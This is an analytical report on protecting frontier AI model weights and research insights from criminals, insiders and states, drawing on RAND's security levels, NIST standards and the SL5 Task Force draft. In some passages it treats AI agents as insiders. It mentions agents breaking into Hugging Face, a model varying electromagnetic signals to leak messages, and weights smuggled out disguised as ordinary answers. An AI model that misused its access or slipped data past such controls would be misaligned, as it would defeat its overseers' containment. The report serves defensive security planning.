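Booth and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. They recommend that firms "permit indirect access only to model weights". For example, a researcher could send a test question to a service that runs the model and get the answer back, without being able to open the file that contains the weights. They suggest that firms consider preventing all human access to the weights. They also recommend further safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as approval by several people and air-gapped environments, which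 have no connection to outside networks. But someone has to maintain the service that reads the file, and a person who can change its software without review might make it output the weights. RAND's SL3 controls deal with this kind of insider in more detail.

NIST takes a different view of the weights in its work on the Cyber AI Profile. In the April essay, it cited them as a case where AI makes no material difference, reasoning that "encrypting model weights is not different from encrypting data in cold storage". Some commenters objected that large language models have features that "exceed standard controls", including weights that are prone to theft.

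Both sides have a point, because they are describing model weights in different states. A weight file in an archive is an ordinary file, and ordinary encryption suits it. When a model is answering customers, its weights have to be available to the chips doing the calculations, on machines that people administer. Encrypting the archive does not protect the weights from an administrator who can read the memory of a running server.

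Megas and colleagues have a separate entry for data in use and give it top priority under Secure. Their discussion of it mostly concerns AI systems that reveal private information in their answers. They add that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access while running. That rule works for a hospital model trained on patient records. But the weights of a frontier model trained largely on public web pages would count as barely sensitive under it, regardless of what a thief could do with them.

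The European draft probably doesn't cover an administrator who misuses her account to copy a file, leaving that to other standards. It focuses on attempts by "unauthorized third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and the administrator is an insider who alters nothing. Its confidentiality measures could cover some ways of getting information out of a model, but this kind of misuse is a matter of conventional computer security, which the draft excludes.

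### What the documents leave out

Most of the AI-specific texts address organisations that use AI, which mainly need to know whether their chatbots will leak data or obey malicious instructions. An organisation that rents its model from a developer doesn't hold the weights. A frontier developer has the same problems, but it must also protect the original model, on which thousands of customers may depend. SP 800-218A is written for developers but covers only the stages before deployment, and the overlay that might cover the later stages does not yet exist.

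RAND grades its requirements by the type of attacker they are meant to stop, but none of these documents does. NIST's baselines depend on how much harm a failure would cause. A firm at the high baseline has acknowledged that a breach would do severe harm, but it has not shown that its defences would stop a criminal gang, let alone an intelligence service.

These texts make some reference to state attackers. SP 800-53 lists foreign intelligence entities among the threats it addresses, along with human error and natural disasters. Megas and colleagues mention advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay hidden for long periods and often work for governments), but only as attackers that AI tools could help defenders profile. Booth and colleagues tell developers to include weight theft in their risk modelling but don't specify which thieves to plan for. As a result, two developers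 could follow the same text faithfully, one planning for a lone hacker and the other for a hostile state, and build very different defences.

One defence of this omission is that general standards have to work for small firms that no intelligence service will ever target, and strict requirements for everyone would waste money. Rating systems by the harm a breach would cause also directs more protection to the most valuable ones, which are often those that states want. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which has much heavier requirements, suggests that an overlay can supply what is missing. For the dishonest administrator, at least, the catalogue already includes a suitable control, but no baseline requires it.

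Distillation is harder for general standards to cover, because access controls let paying customers through. Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring and limiting how heavily people use a model. This is the right kind of measure, but they apply it during development, before customers have accounts.

General cybersecurity standards cover algorithmic insights better than most AI-specific ones do. ISO/IEC 27001 applies to information in any form, so a developer could use it to restrict what researchers post in a staff forum like the one at OpenAI. Whether it did so would depend on its own risk assessment. The AI-specific texts focus more on models, data and code than on what researchers tell each other.

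The newer texts are more useful when the insider is an AI agent. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to give AI systems their own traceable identities, grant them only the permissions their role requires, and prepare to cut off their access to data, tools and networks during an incident. A careful firm could apply the general standards' rules for accounts and incident response to agents, but those standards include no advice to treat an agent as something that might misuse its access. The break-in at Hugging Face gives developers good reason to follow the advice from Megas and colleagues before NIST finishes the profile.

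## Which measures would stop organised criminals and insiders from stealing a model?

General standards leave each developer to decide which thieves to guard against. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND chose the SL3 measures in a 2024 study, after examining how attackers at every level of capability might steal a model's weights.

### Scoring the ways to steal a model

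RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. They include familiar office risks, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, as well as bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's software and breaking in with guns. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

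The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores that RAND published:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking people (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
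| Expanding access after getting in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with outside code that the developer builds in | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading signals that leak from a running machine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

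An attack "succeeds" here if it merely helps the thief get nearer to the weights, and the victim is assumed to be an average technology company with basic defences. A 5 for social engineering therefore doesn't mean that a gang has an 80% chance of stealing the model. But each score is for one operation. If five gangs each had an independent 30% chance of success, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one succeeded.

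The scores are judgements. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers combined the experts' numbers, ranges and remarks into what they call a conceptual "center of mass", and set aside opinions that documented attacks contradicted. They did not attack a test system to check the scores, or build one to check the measures.

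That matters less for criminals than for states, because the public record contains many criminal attacks. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked several as likely to change very fast, including those for social engineering and all the AI-specific attacks. Its estimate that OC3 attackers had only a 20–40% chance of succeeding at distillation came well before the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026.

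RAND used the scores to help decide which measures belong at which level. As a rule, a measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. A level can therefore leave out defences against a vector that has almost a one-in-five chance of working. For example, getting an agent hired scores 1 for OC3, so the scores alone would not have put any defence against it into SL3. SL3 does require background checks, as part of its programme against insiders. The scoring rule is one reason to read RAND's definition of SL3, which includes the word "likely", as a claim about odds.

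### From SL1 to SL4

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Where the weights are | Deadline for security updates | Security staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centres, encrypted | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity (OC2) | Only on servers, never on laptops | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | A qualified team on call at all hours |
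| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | In a few central locations, behind interfaces that resist copying | For critical updates, 2 days for personal devices and 7 for production systems | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | On physically separate machines, with hardware limits on output | As SL3 | About 100 people |

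Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A firm can meet much of SL1 by using modern cloud services. SL2 requires good ordinary practice applied everywhere, plus a test by an outside firm before the developer treats the system as secure. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL5, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, requires protections that did not exist when RAND wrote its report.

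RAND offered its 2024 lists as guidance for security teams, not as a standard. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) comes much closer to a standard. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, to address 31 high-feasibility attack vectors, close to the 29 that the 2024 table scores above 1 for OC3. Auditors already use the NIST catalogue, so a customer or regulator could check these controls more easily than the earlier descriptions.

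RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them gradually within six to 12 months, but a developer that has to rebuild its research tools may take longer. The details below come from the 2024 benchmark for SL3, and some numbers may differ in the 2026 controls.

### What an SL3 developer would have to do

An SL3 developer keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers. Researchers cannot make another copy for convenience. The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys are not used for less secure work or shared with other companies. Anyone coming from a public area has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards regularly search the premises, for example every hour for intruders and every month for hidden devices. Many of the other measures depend on central storage, because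 strict rules for the official copy achieve little if someone has left another copy on a test server.

Even authorised staff get only indirect access to the weights, as Booth and colleagues recommend, through software interfaces that make copying hard. RAND suggests several designs, including one that offers only functions the security team has reviewed, such as taking a customer's text and returning the model's answer. Reviewers have to consider how a thief could misuse each function. Even a function that returns one chosen weight could expose the whole model, because a short program could call it for every weight in turn.

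A second design lets researchers run any code on a sealed server but limits how much data can leave it. One of RAND's examples is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is about 0.35% of the weights of a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts.

The quota slows a thief with one account much more than a thief with many. A thief can shrink the weights before sending them, and RAND advises planning for a version with only four bits per weight. If the developer stores the one-terabyte model at 16 bits per weight, the shrunken copy would be 250 gigabytes. One researcher who spent the whole quota on theft would need about 21 years to send it, while an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. Together, the 50 quotas would allow 600 gigabytes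 out a year, far more than RAND's example of a safe total, which is 1% of the weights. A developer that adopted the quota would therefore need to cap the total as well.

For the most flexible work, engineers can use the weights freely on computers that have no outside connections, in a room that no phone or storage device may enter or leave. This costs more and is harder to provide for a large research team. All these designs would disrupt existing research. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging models, or for studying how they work internally, gives full access to the weights and so is incompatible with these designs.

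The benchmark also limits how many people get each kind of access, allowing 100 to run their own code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights. Some experts told RAND that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better interfaces ease the conflict, because a researcher who can do the job without reading the weights doesn't need to be among the few who can copy them.

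At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. These rules stop a lone administrator from secretly changing the service that reads the weights. Each time staff want to copy the full model, several people, including a senior executive, must approve a fixed number of copies. RAND warns that an override button, or a way to reach the files directly, would let one person bypass all these controls.

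Outside services get no access to the weights. This is sensible, because a developer can lose control of a model without anyone breaking in. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Employees' computers need protection too, since a thief who controls one can do whatever its owner can. Only devices that meet the security rules can join the company network, and that includes printers and thermostats. Wherever possible, software enforces the rules so that nobody has to remember them. For example, the company disables USB ports for unapproved devices. This is a better defence than a training course, because anyone can buy a $180 cable that gives an attacker full control of a computer. To show why security shouldn't depend on people avoiding mistakes, RAND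 cites the millions of emails that people sent to Mali's .ml addresses instead of the US military's .mil addresses.

To stop insiders, the developer checks every employee's background and screens those with access to the weights or sensitive systems every six months. It tells staff that it monitors how people use the weights, and gives them an easy way to report worrying behaviour. A US Department of Defense report cited by RAND found that people had noticed something concerning before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that led to a conviction. This supports asking colleagues to speak up. But the figure doesn't measure how many innocent people behave in similar ways, and treating every unhappy employee as a suspect would soon make more employees unhappy.

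Automatic monitoring checks for unusual traffic, and staff inspect a sample of sensitive activity by hand. The developer plants honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake weight file that no employee has reason to open. RAND kept honeypots in the benchmark, although many experts thought them ineffective, because they might reveal an intruder before the real theft.

Finally, the developer pays a highly skilled outside team to attack the system. The team receives the design, the code and an employee's login details, so that it can act as an insider as well as a hacker. The developer must also maintain two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely. The testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if they break through either one. This is the closest the benchmark comes to testing whether the defences would prevent theft. It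 also creates business for security testers, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists the security company's own chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author of the 2024 study. Outside testing is ordinary practice in other industries, but the developer should still choose testers who don't benefit if the system passes.

### A theft that starts with a phishing email

A criminal group might email an engineer a link to a fake copy of the company's login page. At a firm with only SL1 defences, RAND scores the group's chances of tricking someone and of expanding its access at more than 80% each, and its chance of finding a less secure copy of the weights at 40–60%. If those steps were independent, the chance of completing all three would be between about 26% and 60%. This is only a rough illustration, because RAND did not design the scores to be multiplied.

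At an SL3 firm, an attempt to phish an engineer should fail at the login page. The engineer needs a hardware security key to access anything sensitive, a measure that starts at SL2. The key checks the website's address, so it will not respond to a fake page. Even with a working password, the criminals could not connect from their own computer, because the network accepts only approved devices.

They might therefore try to take over the engineer's laptop, perhaps with an infected attachment. Fast updates close the known flaws, but the same scores give OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of finding and using an unknown one. RAND prudently assumes that they will sometimes succeed, and most of what is distinctive about SL3 concerns what happens after they have taken over the laptop.

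The criminals use the laptop to search the network for a copy of the weights. They find no stray copies, and if they open the decoy, the security team receives an alert. They then try the engineer's access. This engineer is not one of the 20 people who can make copies, so the interface returns only answers or a trickle of data, not the file.

The criminals could instead edit the interface's code so that it sends the weights out. A second person has to approve the change, and a security reviewer has to look at it. To get past them, the criminals need either a second compromised account and a careless reviewer, or a malicious change that looks like routine maintenance. If the change goes through, they still have to transfer hundreds of gigabytes without being caught by software that monitors for such transfers.

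A bribed engineer would already have a genuine key and an approved laptop, and so could skip the first half of this scenario. The login and device controls would not stop the engineer, so the firm would depend on the copy-resistant interface, the second approver and the monitoring. The same three controls stop an outsider who has taken over an engineer's account, which is why RAND says that work against insiders also reduces the risk from people who can impersonate them.

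The criminals' best remaining option may be to tamper with outside software, which need not involve employees at all. AI developers build their systems on large amounts of outside code, and a malicious change to one popular component could end up running on the same machines as the weights. SL3 requires the code that handles the weights to use as little outside software as possible, all of it well established. This reduces the number of components a thief could corrupt, but someone still has to detect any that are compromised.

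### Why know-how needs separate protection

Many of these controls work because the weights are large and sit in a few places. Copying a frontier model through an interface limited to 400 kilobytes an hour would take decades. But the same limit would let out about 200 pages of plain text in an hour, enough for a detailed account of how the developer trained the model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five grades of attacker. They followed the 2024 study's method, with 20 experts taking part in a May 2025 workshop, half of them remotely in their own time. They produced a list of 44 attack vectors and a benchmark for each level. Like the 2024 study's results, these rest on judgement.

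A developer has to protect the weights as well, because someone who has them can work out some of the methods that produced them. But it can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a firm that pursues level 4 for its weights and stays at ISL2 for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

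One training method can exist in several forms at once, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not match particular controls to particular kinds of insight. Encrypting the code, for example, does not stop someone from learning the method from a slide made for executives, an unguarded screen or a researcher who describes it at a conference.

Their participants thought that attacking through people, or exploiting weaknesses in a firm's staff and procedures, was highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. RAND's experts had given amateurs the lowest possible score for using bribery to steal weights. The difference makes sense, because an amateur might pick up an idea in conversation but is unlikely to persuade an engineer to smuggle out a terabyte of data.

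The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know the whole of anything important. OpenAI's staff forum did the opposite by gathering discussions of its latest work in one place.

ISL1 and ISL2 consist mainly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme against insider threats, separate sections of the network and checks on suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers could begin on all three levels now. From ISL4 upwards, the measures would change how researchers live and work. They include isolated facilities with shielding to stop signals leaking out, government-style vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication.

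Compartmentalisation slows research even at the lower levels, because researchers often make progress by hearing about one another's failures. If a developer hides too much, two teams may spend months on the same mistake. Some insights also lose their value within weeks, when another company discovers them independently, so spending heavily to keep them secret would achieve very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each developer decide what deserves protection, and say that some insights may do more good if published. That is a reasonable limit for a technical framework, but it means that two firms at ISL3 could be protecting very different things.

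### What SL4 adds and what SL3 leaves open

State agencies have capabilities that few criminals have. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 20–40% chance of having a ready supply of unknown software flaws, and OC4 attackers a 60–80% chance. They gave the same estimates for wiretapping. With enough of these flaws, an attacker could defeat the software that enforces SL3's rules, so SL4 enforces the most important ones in hardware.

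Connections between the weights and the outside world pass through simple devices that cannot run arbitrary code, and the developer limits output physically, for example with low-capacity cables. This limit is one option for researchers' access at SL3 and covers every continuous connection at SL4. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, where available, to protect the weights while the chips use them. Proposed changes to the interface code wait at least 24 hours, so that a thief cannot write and approve one overnight. The developer also needs four independent layers of defence instead of two. Investors undergo vetting too, in case one uses influence over the company to weaken its security.

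This would be hard for a company with customers, as the output limit shows. RAND suggests limiting total output to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says the figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year. If a token averages four characters, each protected site could send out about 400 tokens a second, enough for roughly ten customers at a time if each receives 40 tokens a second. This might be tolerable if the protected site is a single server, but a data centre could not run a popular service under that limit. The experts argued heatedly about output limits, and those who thought them incompatible with normal use had a reasonable argument.

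A developer at SL3 would lack most of these measures, so it would still rely on software and trusted administrators to protect the weights on running machines. Several insiders working together could also steal the weights, since a rule requiring two approvals fails if both approvers have been bribed.

SL3 is mainly a defence against theft, though some of its measures also help against sabotage. For instance, the developer regularly compares its security software with a clean reference copy, which can reveal tampering as well as mistakes. But the output limits would not stop someone who only wants to damage a model, because that does not require sending out hundreds of gigabytes.

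The 2024 benchmark also assumes that insiders are human. Background checks and signed warnings do nothing to stop an AI agent like those that broke into Hugging Face. The copy-resistant interface and the output limits would restrict an agent as much as a person, provided that it cannot change them. The approval rule is weaker protection. It requires two people, which prohibits one agent from approving another's change, but engineers could formally comply by approving agents' changes without reading them.

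## What would it take to withstand the most capable states?

RAND's security level 5 (SL5) is for companies facing OC5 attacks, in which a leading state might put roughly 1,000 experts to work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The most detailed attempt to specify what SL5 requires is version 0.1 of a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026.

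The task force developed within the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit. Six people wrote the draft, working with about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. They thank OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but add that those thanked do not necessarily endorse the contents. Helping with the draft did not commit any developer to building what it describes.

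### Why the draft begins with buildings and chips

The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. A company can rewrite its access rules in that time, but it cannot put up a shielded building or redesign a chip, so version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare.

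An edition of Thiergart and colleagues' standard updated in June 2026 has 43 controls, compared with 262 in RAND's proposal for SL3, because it leaves out nearly everything a firm could do quickly. A developer that met all 43 would still fall short of SL5. They plan to base the full version on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

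Starting late could be expensive. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. In TIME's *Exclusive Report*, Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, says that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted".

The target date comes from forecasts about automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a developer whose models can nearly do that research by themselves, a stage OpenAI expects models to reach by 2028. A state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones. Thiergart and colleagues also expect developers at that stage to gain more from using their best models internally than from selling access to them, so they can propose a network that serves no outside customers.

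That second expectation matters a great deal to the design. If customers still cover most of the developer's costs in 2028, the developer will also want to run its best model, or a very similar one, on ordinary servers, where a state could steal it.

Developers may also disagree about how much protection automated research needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that recommends SL4, one level below SL5, for models at this stage, and only on the understanding that "this must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

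### A network inside a network

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks of a better way to train its main model. She can't work on it from home because the SL5 network has no outside connections. She has to go to a "Red Zone", a room that follows an applicable part of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where people handle classified intelligence.

She enters through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind her. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with soundproofing and radio shielding. The room has no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows unless a safety code requires one.

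Inside, she writes her code and tries it on a small model. This part of the network can join offices and data centres in different cities through encrypted links. It also allows quick experiments with code that humans have not fully reviewed, including code written by AI models, as long as it runs on confined machines with few privileges. Training data and other files from outside go to a separate staging area for screening.

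The main model's weights are kept separately in a weight enclave, a more isolated network within the SL5 network. Each enclave must fit inside one building. The developer trains, runs, fine-tunes and studies the model there. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave. Researchers must submit their changes for testing, after which the developer signs them cryptographically, and the chips run only signed code. The chips must also prevent their host computer from reading their memory, which not all current chips can do on their own.

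Sensitive operations on the weights need two authorised people, at least one of whom has passed the highest tier of staff vetting. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds enough of it to act alone.

The cabinets around the machines need shielding, because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a state may be able to read from a distance. The specification requires 100 decibels of attenuation, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might vary those signals to send messages out, though they cite no case of this.

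Keeping the weights in a few small enclaves limits the strictest rules to as few people and programs as possible. But researchers' ideas are outside the enclaves, on the wider network and in the researchers' heads.

### How slow should the way out be?

An enclave has to send out answers and results, and a thief can use the same route. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require hardware that physically limits how much data can leave per second. An intruder who controls every computer in the enclave can't raise the limit, so it should hold even if nobody notices the intrusion. They leave each developer to set the limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

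A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, makes a file of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At an illustrative limit of one megabit (a million bits) per second, the file would take eight million seconds to send, or about 93 days.

| File | Limit per second | Time to send it all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 megabit | 93 days |
| 1 terabyte | 10 megabits | 9 days |
| 1 terabyte | 100 kilobits | 2.5 years |
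| 0.5 terabytes (the same model at four bits per parameter) | 1 megabit | 46 days |
| 0.1 terabytes (a model a tenth of the size) | 1 megabit | 9 days |

A delay of 93 days might defeat a criminal gang, but the attackers in this threat model work for years. At that rate, they could steal nearly four copies in a year. To make stealing one copy take five years, the developer would need to limit outgoing data to about 50 kilobits per second, or 25 if the thief can shrink the weights to four bits each. It would also need to limit the total across all its enclaves, because a thief who controlled ten enclaves holding the same model, each limited to 50 kilobits per second, could take a different tenth from each and have the whole file in about six months.

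A limit that low would obstruct the work SL5 is supposed to protect. At four characters per token, 50 kilobits per second carries about 1,600 tokens a second, enough for about 40 AI agents each writing 40 tokens a second. A company that automates its research might want to run thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, summarising results inside the enclave, or sending out only experiment plans for weaker models to run. These would all help, but they move work either into the enclave, where every program must be tested and signed, or to a less capable model.

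A thief could also disguise the weights as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. The two measures work well together because the hardware limits the total flow of data and the checks reduce the share a thief can use.

Neither measure does much to protect algorithmic insights. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, pointed out in a talk, *Security* (2025), that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. The measures also don't stop sabotage. She thinks sabotage would become a greater danger than theft if China caught up with US developers, because each side would then gain more by holding the other back than by copying it.

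### Training in more than one building

The limit causes the most trouble for developers that train one model across several sites, which they may do because no single site has enough power or chips. The sites have to keep exchanging gradients, which are the corrections to the model's weights that each site has calculated. A full set of gradients can be as large as the model. Sending one terabyte in a minute takes 133 gigabits per second, more than 130,000 times the illustrative limit.

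Thiergart and colleagues would not let enclaves connect directly over a network. Data that exceeds the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. They suggest that a developer might manage one exchange a day this way during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. They call the idea speculative and concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

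They have not decided whether the rule is necessary. It would be easier to relax if long-distance encrypted links were safe against a state. For links elsewhere on the SL5 network, they already require two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a fault in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. This is a sensible precaution against bad engineering, but it would not help against a flaw in the mathematics if both devices used the same encryption method.

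That possibility became less remote in December 2026, when the NSA told agencies to speed up their move to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The companies' names and the details are not public. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other US government bodies it said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten* reported.

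This supports keeping the weights off a developer's encrypted links until the details are clearer, though it doesn't show that anyone can read those links. An agency can record traffic now and decrypt it when it learns how, but a model it can't read for ten years will be worth very little by then.

Training everything in one place also gives an attacker a single site to disable. According to TIME, Gladstone AI claims in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The firm redacted the method, so outsiders can't check the figure. The report draws on more than 100 interviews with intelligence professionals, data-centre executives and others.

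### Can a company vet its own staff against spies?

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close each job comes to the protected models and the systems around them. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. People at SenL-3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, staff give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after staff leave the company. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

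Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be inside at all times. These rules suit a small group of weight custodians, but every room with access to the SL5 network is a Red Zone, including the San Francisco researcher's office. Read literally, the escort rule requires her and all her colleagues to have the highest clearance or a constant escort. A later wording of the screening control, in SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, refers to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which would affect far fewer people.

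The two-person rule exists partly because vetting sometimes fails. RAND's experts gave OC5 attackers a better than 80% chance of getting an agent hired at an average technology company. The rule makes a lone spy's work much harder, but a foreign service with two spies in the company may only have to wait until they are paired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people hold the top clearance and two of them work for the same service. If the company pairs people at random, the chance that a given shift consists of those two is one in 4,950. With three shifts a day, the chance of this happening at least once is about 20% over one year and nearly 60% over four.

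Better vetting would reduce the number of spies, but a private company can check far less than a government can. It can use only the records that the law opens to private firms, and it can't order a government investigation of its staff. Yet their jobs resemble those that government vetting covers. According to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a US government summary, national-security vetting applies to positions that could materially affect national security, even if they involve no classified information.

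Employment law rules out other methods. US federal law bars most private employers from using lie-detector tests. It also generally bars them from preferring citizens unless a law or government contract requires it. Thiergart and colleagues list staff monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question because of those states' laws on privacy, background reports and biometric data such as fingerprints. Many leading AI developers have their headquarters in California.

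The task force is now working on two solutions. One is a formal partnership in which government investigators do the vetting. The task force considers this the stronger option, but it may need a new law. The other is the private system of sensitivity levels, helped by whatever information the government is willing to share.

Government clearances might not suit the industry even if they were available. Thiergart said in her talk that they take too long. She also said that non-citizens make up a very high proportion of the developers' technical staff and may be irreplaceable, though this was her informal impression, not a count. If she is right, a citizens-only rule would remove many of the people who build the models, and companies would need another way to vet engineers whose family and work history are mostly abroad. Thiergart and colleagues have no standard for that yet.

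A related weakness is that the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the Red Zones, whereas a government body has to accredit a room for secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides little against the most capable states, because the person who approves the building works for the company that wants to start using it.

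### The case for a national sprint

Closing these gaps would require government involvement. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, argues for a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Under his proposal, the White House would coordinate the work over two to three years. He gives two reasons why companies will not do enough by themselves.

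A company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a war, as in Nevo's example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't. Arnold (2025) reports in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that opponents of regulation say companies already have strong reasons to protect themselves. That is true of ordinary theft, because the company loses its lead, but it is much less convincing for a backdoor that mostly harms others.

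Nevo's programme has five parts:

- **Software.** The NSA would help developers to audit their code, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund tools that rewrite insecure programs or prove mathematically that they behave as intended.
- **Hardware.** The government would release some of its own anti-tampering technology and map the supply chain for AI parts.
- **People.** Two government security agencies would design the vetting. Nevo accepts that this may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.
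- **Buildings.** A feasibility study would lead to small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. After that would come full-scale sites that the government owns and runs with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
- **Operations.** Every three months the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a hostile state would, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials. Intelligence agencies would also tell companies about threats against them.

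Like the task force, Nevo wants these tools developed now so that the country has the option of using them later. He argues that developing them does not by itself slow anyone down. Arnold, who wants developers treated as strategic national assets, agrees that the work should start now, because secure buildings and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months.

The option is still less useful than it appears, because it helps only if somebody uses it in time. A developer may learn only after training that a model is dangerous enough to need SL5. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could take in such a model in an emergency. But the model would have spent months on less secure machines by then, and moving it would not recover a copy that a state had already stolen. The decision to use a pilot site therefore has to come before training, when the case for it is weakest and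 the drawbacks of waiting for a safer building are greatest.

### Is SL5 attainable?

The usual objection, that no organisation can be fully secured against a state, is correct. Nevo's list of ways to attack an AI developer includes a military takeover, which no company's guards could prevent. RAND never defined SL5 as complete protection, and Thiergart says developers can make attacks "a lot more expensive", not impossible.

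Trying to withstand the most capable states may still be worthwhile. Defences that stop most operations force a state to choose its targets, and delay reduces the value of whatever it steals. If a limit on outbound data stretches the theft of a model's weights over two years, the state ends up with a two-year-old model. This argument is much stronger for weights than for insights.

There is more disagreement about whether a developer could reach SL5 and carry on working. Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. In August 2026, however, RAND said its design for highly secure data centres, which it places at SL5, "can be implemented today using proven technologies". The design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components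 behave correctly.

These two positions are compatible, because RAND's data centres do not allow the full use that Nevo has in mind. They run trained models on fixed software, with few connections and little physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A ministry that needs answers from one unchanging model could accept these limits, but a developer that changes its model and code every day could not. Nobody has yet shown how to give such a developer the same protection.

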